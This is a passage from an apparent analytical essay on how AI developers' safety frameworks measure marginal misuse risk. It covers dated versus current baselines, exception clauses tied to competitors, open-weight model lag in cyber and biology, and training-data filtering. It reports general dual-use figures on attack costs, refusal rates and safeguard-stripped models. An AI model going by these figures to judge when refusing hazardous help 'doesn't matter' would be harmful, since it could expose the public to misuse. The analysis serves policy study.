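Critics object that a baseline fixed in 2021 is out of date. In practice, a company that wants to test people with only the tools of 2021 cannot give them today's search engine, which may answer with AI, or today's web, which contains several more years of pages. Anthropic seems right to admit that the comparison is hard to make, and it becomes harder every year.

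A threshold tied to a past year also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every competitive model gives novices much more help than the tools of 2021 did, the threshold no longer helps a company decide which of its models deserve the most attention. This is not necessarily a fault, since all of those models may need safeguards, but companies then need higher thresholds as well. OpenAI's Critical level for biology, for example, concerns whether a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it is not tied to any year.

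A more serious objection is that a baseline fixed at a past date excludes changes unrelated to AI. Suppose that since 2021 cheaper equipment and newly published human-written manuals have raised a novice's chance of success from 2% to 4%, and a new model then raises it to 8%. The model adds 6 points measured against 2021, which exceeds a 5-point limit, but 4 points measured against everything available today except AI, which does not. The 2021 baseline attributes to the model 2 points that came from equipment and manuals. It can also miss improvements in defence, such as faster vaccine development, that reduce the damage from a successful attack.

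Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the required protections fall as defences improved or as information spread by means other than AI, so it could exclude rivals' models and still account for other changes in the world. SB 53 has the same advantage, because its exemption covers any public source other than foundation models, however new.

The drawback is that nobody can observe a 2026 without AI, whereas records show what people could find and do in 2021. Researchers now use AI to write software, analyse data and draft papers, so it is difficult to tell which results would have appeared anyway. A company could combine the two methods by starting from a fixed year and adding later changes that it can show were independent of AI. That would require judgement about each change, but it would correct the error in the example without including a competitor's model in the baseline.

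### Whether careful developers pay for everyone else's risks

The remaining objection is that a pre-AI baseline burdens careful companies and does little good. Anthropic now makes a version of this argument. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. In 2026 the company described this as a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry.

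This argument is about what a company should do after it has measured a risk, so it is no reason to measure the risk against other companies' models. Anthropic itself promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's models. A company can therefore report the increase in risk since 2021 or 2023 and explain why it cannot remove that increase by acting alone.

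Companies may not stay that candid. GovAI, the research centre where Williams and colleagues work, concluded in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

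The burden on legitimate users is a harder objection to answer. It would be especially heavy if a model refused to provide anything that the tools of 2021 could not. But OpenAI and Anthropic have used their dated baselines in safety frameworks to judge whole models, not single requests, and a pre-AI baseline is easiest to defend for that purpose. A company can use it to decide that a model needs protection, then consider what people can get today when deciding how strictly the model should treat a particular request.

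## The case for a fixed threshold with conditional exceptions

A company can use both kinds of baseline when it decides how to protect a whole model. It first measures the model's danger against a fixed baseline that other companies cannot change, such as the tools of 2021. If the model crosses the threshold, strong safeguards become the default. The company then looks at what other developers have released, and may use weaker safeguards if it meets conditions it published in advance.

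This works because safety frameworks usually contain two kinds of threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum separates in a June 2025 report on its members' policies. The first concerns what a model could do without safeguards, and the second concerns whether the company can acceptably deploy the model or train it further with safeguards in place. Under the mixed position, other developers' releases can affect the second but not the first.

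In the first section's invented example, the new hosted model adds 1 percentage point when measured against a current baseline, so the company never classifies it as dangerous. Under the mixed position, it adds 8 points, which exceeds the company's 5-point limit, so the model requires strong safeguards. The company may still use weaker ones, but it has to justify them.

A fixed threshold with conditional exceptions is attractive because fixed standards and case-by-case judgments both have drawbacks, which the Frontier Model Forum describes. A standard fixed at one date is clear and consistent, but it could hold a company back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and companies may be unable to sustain it without common industry rules. Judging each model by what it adds avoids that problem but permits the gradual build-up described in the previous section, which the Forum calls "risk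 creep". The Forum considers the choice between the two an open question.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the most detailed exception. If another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". Such a release in cybersecurity therefore does not justify relaxing protections in biology. The exception also does not change the danger rating of OpenAI's own model.

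OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. A forecast that a rival is about to release something dangerous isn't enough. But the company does not define rigorous confirmation or name any outside party that has to agree.

OpenAI must also assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The standard of proof seems lower here, since OpenAI has to confirm the rival's release but only "assess" the effect of its own response. The Frontier Model Forum blurs this difference by using the words "rigorously confirm" for the judgement about overall risk.

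"Overall risk" most naturally means the risk in a world where the rival's model already exists, so this condition uses a current baseline. In the example, removing safeguards that work perfectly would add 10 successes per 1,000 novices if everyone they stopped would switch to an open-weight model, but 45 if only half would. The increase therefore depends heavily on how many people would switch, and OpenAI does not specify how large an increase would count as meaningful.

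The third condition is that OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object. OpenAI does not specify how much of its reasoning it would publish, or how early.

Finally, to avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. This takes real effort if the rival runs a hosted model with some refusal training and patchy monitoring. But almost any safeguards will be more protective if the rival has published its weights and users can strip out every safeguard. When the rival's model is open-weight, then, OpenAI's own assessment of overall risk is almost the only limit on how far it can relax its safeguards.

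OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, so these terms may change.

### Comparisons that need no exception

OpenAI can also consider other companies' models in its decisions without any of these conditions. Before OpenAI deploys a High-capability model, its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" by reviewing rival models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how their developers protect them.

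OpenAI does not explain how much this should count. Nothing in the text stops the group from concluding that modest safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available, and the company would then have no adjustment to announce. That reading may be too suspicious, since a special clause for lowering the requirements would be pointless if the ordinary review could do the same thing.

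The policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025 had a similar loophole. The company measured a model's danger against the online resources of 2023. But to show that its safeguards were adequate, it had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools", with no date set for those tools. As open-weight models improved, the same leak from a Claude model would add less to what attackers already had, so the same safeguards could pass more easily without Anthropic invoking an exception.

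### How Anthropic's exception changed

Anthropic's 2023 exception for extreme emergencies was very narrow. GovAI quotes the policy's example of a "clearly bad actor" expanding its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much wider clause. The company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems. It kept the same wording in May 2025.

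This clause was looser than OpenAI's. It let Anthropic act on a forecast and set no standard for confirming the facts. It also did not commit Anthropic to staying stricter than the rival, although the Frontier Model Forum credits Anthropic with a commitment to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer". Anthropic did go further than OpenAI in one respect, by promising to press for regulation.

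The clause was also easy to miss because Anthropic put it in a footnote to the rule on amending the policy. The policy's opening sentence described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Someone who read only the summary would not have learned that a competitor's behaviour could lower the requirements.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. These protections include filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users and precautions against theft of the weights. Anthropic moved more demanding measures, such as security against the most capable state-backed thieves, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

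GovAI describes this as a change in Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. For future, more dangerous models, it now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to the July 2026 edition, "Commitments Related to Competitors", gives the details. The first two rows of the table apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

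| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection as far as it can tell, and to delay until it does |
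| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which a single competitor has weak protections. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in that case, because Anthropic has no lead and cannot say that every competitor has contained the risk. The 2024 footnote covered roughly this situation. However, Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

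Anthropic has also set rules for using marginal risk as an argument. If it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain the comparison in a published risk report. The report must cover how Anthropic's models and protections compare with competitors', the expected benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These rules make the argument more visible and harder to use casually, but they do not limit how much risk it can justify.

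### Promises a company can afford to keep

Supporters of exceptions argue that a company will eventually break a promise that is too burdensome to keep, and that it is better to admit the limits in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 revision, made a related argument for that change. GovAI reports that one justification was that the old policy discouraged honest assessment, because a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause.

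Karnofsky also emphasised how much work the existing protections had taken, and argued that the top security level defined by RAND, a US research organisation, is not currently achievable. A company that had made that level a condition of continuing would have to stop for an unknown time while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky would rather set ambitious goals that staff can reach.

A pause could still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would at present, because there may be a long period when a company cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic had already allowed for such a period in its 2025 policy, noting that it might be unable to rule out a risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone during that period would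 look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

GovAI compared three courses open to Anthropic if it could not build adequate protections in time:

- It could keep its commitment to pause, and pause.
- It could keep the commitment but invoke the exception.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

GovAI preferred the last option. It objected to invoking the exception because the company would have an incentive to argue that its marginal contribution was small even when it wasn't. The same objection applies to any policy in which a company judges its own case for an exception, including OpenAI's.

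GovAI still saw drawbacks in the change. It thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that disclosing high risk in a report would attract less attention than a pause. It worried less than some critics because it had never thought a pause likely. It also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made unconditionally with fairly little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain capability.

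Others objected to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) described Anthropic as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to the argument about promises a developer can realistically keep. In the rewrite, Anthropic kept the protections it had already built as unconditional commitments and turned those it thought it couldn't achieve alone into recommendations. Its experience gives less support to exceptions as a remedy. Anthropic had a broad exception from October 2024 and could have kept its demanding commitments until it needed to use the exception, but it replaced those commitments anyway.

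### Exceptions for security against theft

An exception is easier to justify when a safeguard exists only to prevent model theft, because nobody needs to steal weights that are no better than ones they can download. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's framework in mid-2025 allowed the company to adjust its security levels for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of other widely available models, provided those other models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

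This second condition prevents Google from citing a model that has already proved harmful. But a lack of demonstrated harm is weak evidence of safety when a model is new, or when people run it on their own computers, where no developer can see what they do.

Google also had a much broader reservation. It recommended some protections for the industry as a whole, because their value to society falls if only some companies adopt them. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this wording did not require Google to confirm anything about a particular rival or to keep stronger safeguards than that rival. Google revised the framework in September 2025.

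The European Union has a narrower version in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. The Code's other safety commitments still apply, so a company cannot use the exemption to justify weaker protection against misuse by its own customers.

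Under the Code's provision for "similarly safe or safer models", a company can skip the independent outside evaluation otherwise expected for a particular risk if its model is no more dangerous than a suitable reference model. Its model must score no more than negligibly higher on benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. The company also needs good insight into the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes it has this insight if the reference model is its own.

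Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's exceptions, this comparison requires a reference model whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable, so a dangerous model released by a careless rival would not qualify. The provision saves a company from repeating work on a model that resembles a safe one.

### What a company can know about its rivals

Exceptions depend on facts about other companies, some of which are much easier to check than others. A company can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it as thoroughly as its own models. It also knows that any user can remove those safeguards. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is therefore realistic for open-weight models, although even a careful test can miss abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get better performance out of a model.

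Hosted models are harder to assess than open-weight models. A company can test which requests a rival's model refuses, but it can't see how well the rival monitors its users, how quickly it bans them or which customers it exempts from its filters. Public documents may describe these measures, but a rival that has published little about its safeguards may still have good ones. Refusals can also hide what the model is able to do, so the company may misjudge both the safeguards and the capabilities that the exception depends on.

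Anthropic's current commitments depend partly on what competitors will "soon" develop, but outsiders may have no direct evidence about models still in development. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

The default when evidence is unclear matters as much as the conditions themselves. Under its clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming the facts about a rival, so uncertainty keeps them in place. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty leaves them inactive. A competitor that keeps its work secret would therefore make it harder for OpenAI to lower its safeguards but easier for Anthropic to proceed without a delay.

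Commercial pressure makes these judgements less reliable. A company that wants to release a model benefits if it overestimates its rival's capabilities or underestimates its rival's safeguards. Two companies could relax their standards at the same time, each believing it was still the more protective. At least one would be wrong, and they might not find out without seeing each other's evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies could share information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, and commit to standards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline". Sharing would help prevent two companies from relaxing their safeguards together. The proposed standard is less demanding than OpenAI's, which requires a company to stay ahead of the careless developer, and the Forum does not explain whether "baseline" means typical practice or the weakest practice.

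Anthropic favours letting third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. Until governments require this, Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could take on this role voluntarily. An outside body with access to several companies could compare their safeguards directly, and would have less to gain than the developers would from finding that an exception applied.

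### Does the threshold really stay fixed?

Critics of the mixed position argue that an exception turns a fixed baseline into a moving one. If a rival's open-weight model is a perfect substitute for a company's own, the company adds almost nothing to the overall risk by relaxing its safeguards, and nearly any safeguard it keeps is stricter than the rival's. It could then satisfy OpenAI's conditions and end up with much the same protections as a company that had used a current baseline from the start.

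The two approaches do differ when risk rises gradually. In the previous section's example, where five open-weight releases each add 4 points, every company could proceed under a current baseline.

Suppose instead that all five developers measure danger against the tools of 2021 and have an exception like OpenAI's. The second model crosses the 5-point threshold, and its developer cannot claim the exception because no rival has released a model above it. If the developer keeps its promise, the series stops there. Anthropic's 2024 clause was weaker because it would have let the company act on a forecast that another developer was about to cross the threshold.

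If the second company ignores the threshold and publishes its model, the third can cite that as a dangerous release with no effective safeguards. The third company must still show that releasing its own model would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Raising a novice's chance of success from 10% to 14% means another 40 successes per 1,000 novices. Many people would call that meaningful, but the company might reply that 4 percentage points is less than its original limit of 5. The fourth and fifth companies could make the same argument.

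A company could close this gap by setting a numerical limit for what counts as "meaningful" and applying it to the total increase from all exceptions since the first dangerous release, including other companies' exceptions. If the limit were 5 points above the 10% left by the second company's release, the third company could proceed but the fourth could not.

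## Whether open-weight models supply what a hosted model refuses

A current baseline and an exception like OpenAI's both depend on the factual claim that someone a hosted model refuses can get equally good help from an open-weight model. This is true of some requests but not others, and for many the answer changes within months.

Williams and colleagues break the claim into parts. They imagine a company that lowers its safeguards to match those of a competitor whose model is equally capable. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if three conditions hold:

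1. Malicious people know about the competitor's model.
2. They can switch to it with little difficulty.
3. They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. They also assume that the two models are equally capable, which is often untrue of a new hosted model and the open-weight models available when it comes out.

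### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this lag for general ability. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available hosted model first scored at least as well on a combined index of benchmarks to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

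The 64 days is a minimum because Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to reach the levels of ability between the previous best open-weight model's and its own, and hosted models had passed those lower levels earlier. Raschka could date only public releases, and developers may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

Other estimates vary with the subject and the test. The research group Epoch AI has published one for general ability, and its researcher Barry made a separate one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

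| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
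| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models by much less than they did two years ago, but the gap has not shrunk steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average at around three months by October 2025, and the following spring it was four.

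Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This is probably because developers can train their models towards a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI found a similar difference with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had placed between Anthropic's recent Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. On CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A company that cites public scores to show that people can get the same help elsewhere may therefore be overstating its case.

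How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network attack it got only as far as one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

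The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did on about 20 of them.

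Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new and better-defended networks, and found that the open-weight Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June. AISI concluded that open-weight models' lag behind hosted ones had stayed about the same, while the models anyone can download had become more capable. Hosted models had made unusually large gains in the spring, and in July AISI had declined to predict whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

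### What testers have found in biology

There is much less evidence on biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cybersecurity results. When CAISI tested models on sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. A detailed wrong answer would have scored as well as a correct one, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2's answers were accurate or useful.

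SaferAI, a nonprofit, did test ability and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests on it. The Next Web took these results from another news report and gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how close the models were in biology alone.

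General science tests suggest that open-weight models may be only slightly behind hosted ones in knowledge. On multiple-choice biology, chemistry and physics questions written by PhD-level experts, CAISI scored the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 91% and three leading hosted models at between 91% and 96%. The same hosted models were far ahead at building attacks from known software flaws, scoring between 38% and 57% to GLM-5.2's 21%. An open-weight model can evidently be close to the best at answering hard questions and still be well behind at long practical tasks. OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss measured hazardous biological ability directly, but it covered models about a year older than these. Finding out how much a novice would achieve with a model's answers takes a trial with people, not only a test of the model.

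### Whether people would find the model and manage to use it

As Williams and colleagues point out, a malicious person who does not know of a more helpful model may keep using a famous one. If the company behind the famous model lowered that model's safeguards, that person would become more dangerous even though nothing new had become available.

In cybersecurity, anyone who follows the news could now learn which open-weight models are strongest. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.AI's own warning about how capable GLM-5.3 was at finding and exploiting flaws. Government institutes also publish comparisons. Much less public information of this kind exists about biology, so a malicious person would find it harder to know which model to choose and whether to trust its answers.

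The safeguards in a downloaded model are a weak obstacle. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten attack-development tasks that stated no such purpose. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that thousands of model versions with their safeguards deliberately removed are available online, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues note that one person can alter a model and pass it on to many users, so most of those users don't need to know how to alter it themselves. How well such versions work is less certain, and CAISI tested none of them.

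Running the largest models takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 has 750 billion, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular's report on its own tests of the model. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. That is many times what the graphics card in a home computer holds, and CAISI used data-centre chips. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the most advanced open-weight models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced people, who have the computing power and expertise to run and alter them.

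Z.AI co-wrote that argument and has an interest in it. The barrier is real but falling. GLM-5.3, which Barry ranks as the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity, has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, less than half as many as its predecessor. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A person without access to a data centre may therefore have to wait perhaps a year for a given ability, while someone who can rent one waits a few months.

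The easiest way to use an open-weight model is to pay a company to run it. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own service at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A legitimate user whom a hosted model has wrongly refused could switch to another paid service in minutes. A malicious user could too, but the company running the model can monitor its customers and ban them.

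Money is a small obstacle to using AI models for cyberattacks. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost roughly $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) got GLM-5.3 to do serious offensive work for about $1,000 of computing. They are specialists, though, and a novice with the same budget might not have known what to ask for or how to set up the model.

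### When two models are better than one

Williams and colleagues think the third condition, that people gain nothing from using both models, is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. In the first section's invented example, a novice succeeds 9% of the time with today's open-weight models and 10% with the new hosted model. Suppose a novice who can use both succeeds 14% of the time, because each model makes up for some of the other's mistakes. Removing the hosted model's safeguards would then add 5 percentage points instead of 1, or 50 successes per 1,000 novices instead of 10. A company that tested the two models only separately would still estimate an increase of 1 point.

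When an open-weight model is available, how much a hosted model's refusal matters depends on the request. If the open-weight model has correctly answered a factual question, a hosted model can add little beyond confirmation. But a person can get stuck at many points in a long project, and a hosted model that is better at some of them could help the person finish when they otherwise would not.

Combining models also makes refusals less effective. A hosted model that declines the dangerous part of a project may still help with parts that look harmless, so the person needs an open-weight model only for the rest. The open-weight model can supply the missing part even if it is a poor substitute for the hosted one overall.

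### What six months of refusals can achieve

Suppose a hosted model is the first to reach a dangerous capability, and open-weight models reach it six months later. If everyone the hosted model refuses would use an open-weight model instead, its refusals can prevent harm for six months at most, because after that the open-weight models help just as much. Say 100 novices a month attempt some harmful task, and they succeed 15% of the time with the hosted model and 9% of the time with today's open-weight models. Refusing them prevents 6 successes a month, or 36 over the six months.

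The result changes if only half of the novices would switch and the others would fall back on the tools of 2021, with a 2% chance of success. Refusals then prevent 9.5 successes a month at first and 6.5 a month after the open-weight models have caught up. The lag therefore limits the effect of refusals on capable, determined people much more than their effect on everyone else. The lag is also effectively shorter than six months if a rival's poorly guarded hosted model reaches the same level sooner.

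Even a temporary delay can help a great deal if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when people with access to the best hosted models can act before the same abilities spread without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders from April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before a comparable open-weight model arrived. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has reason to present its restricted release as a success.

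Finding a software flaw protects users only after the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from security fixes that a software maker had published but not yet delivered to its users. If fixes reach users slowly, many known flaws can still be open when a head start of several months ends.

Defenders also gain when weights are released. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate this benefit, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos says criminals who hold data to ransom can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. If that is right, a month before release is worth more to defenders than a month after it.

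A delay may be harder to use in biology. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers at once, but there is no equivalent for a new pathogen. The measures that would help, such as the stricter screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues recommend, depend on many companies and governments. Six months could be enough to begin that work but probably not to finish it.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already settled the dispute over restricting Mythos Preview. This was premature. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, scored 21% on CAISI's test of building attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57%, so the restriction was still keeping from attackers a capability they could not download. By the autumn the argument was much stronger for Mythos Preview, but it does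 not settle whether to restrict the next hosted model that moves ahead, because open-weight models would have to catch up again.

Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a little more time by delaying release. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service 12 days before it published the weights, and Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. These delays are short compared with a lag of several months, but they are useful because defenders already know exactly which abilities are about to spread.

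### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights

An open-weight model is less able to supply what a hosted model refuses if it never learned the relevant facts. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, where someone who alters the model can recover it. Filtering the training text removes hazardous material before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep knowledge of biological threats out of a model. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on text filtered in stages to remove material related to biological threats and others on unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on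 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

Filtering also took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. However, the filter discarded many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. Casper and colleagues cite a second research group that also greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. But OpenAI's researchers found a version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, which suggests that the details of the method matter.

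In the evidence Casper and colleagues reviewed, filtering gives lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but does much less about narrow topics or general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering. Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so filtering's success in those models is encouraging but doesn't show that it would work in one as large as Kimi K3.

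O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore makes a model a poor source of hazardous facts but doesn't stop it from explaining a document the user already has. For someone who can obtain the material but has trouble understanding it, a filtered model could still be a good substitute for a hosted one.

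Filtering also has to be widespread to make much difference, because anyone who knows about one capable unfiltered model can use that instead. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered, so a company that hosts its own model will usually have to test an open-weight model to find out whether it has a particular kind of knowledge.

### Which requests have a substitute

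Established facts and explanations are the easiest kind of refused content to get from another model. Leading open-weight models answer difficult science questions almost as well as hosted ones, and people can use them cheaply without running the models themselves. When a hosted model refuses a textbook-level question, it mostly inconveniences people who then ask another model. The main exception is a field that open-weight developers have successfully filtered out of their models.

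Open-weight models can also substitute for hosted models on short, well-defined cybersecurity tasks, after a delay of about four months on AISI's tests. They have taken longer to catch up on sustained attacks on whole networks, but by the end of 2026 people could download roughly the ability that the best hosted models had offered in June. A company can reasonably treat these older abilities as available to skilled attackers, but it has less reason to assume that a novice could use them.

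Open-weight models do not yet replace the newest hosted models on tasks where the hosted models have just moved ahead, so refusals do the most good on those tasks. A company that releases such a model cannot defend weak safeguards by pointing out that open-weight models may match it in six months, because people could use its model to do harm in the meantime.

Specialised help with biological weapons is the hardest case to judge. GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer sensitive questions than American hosted models, and SaferAI's results suggest it is not far behind them in ability. But these tests measure what a model can answer, not whether it can give a novice in a laboratory the weeks of accurate guidance and help with mistakes they would need. A company that treats an open-weight model as a full substitute for that kind of help is assuming something nobody has publicly shown.

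## How AI search answers and AI-written pages change what is public

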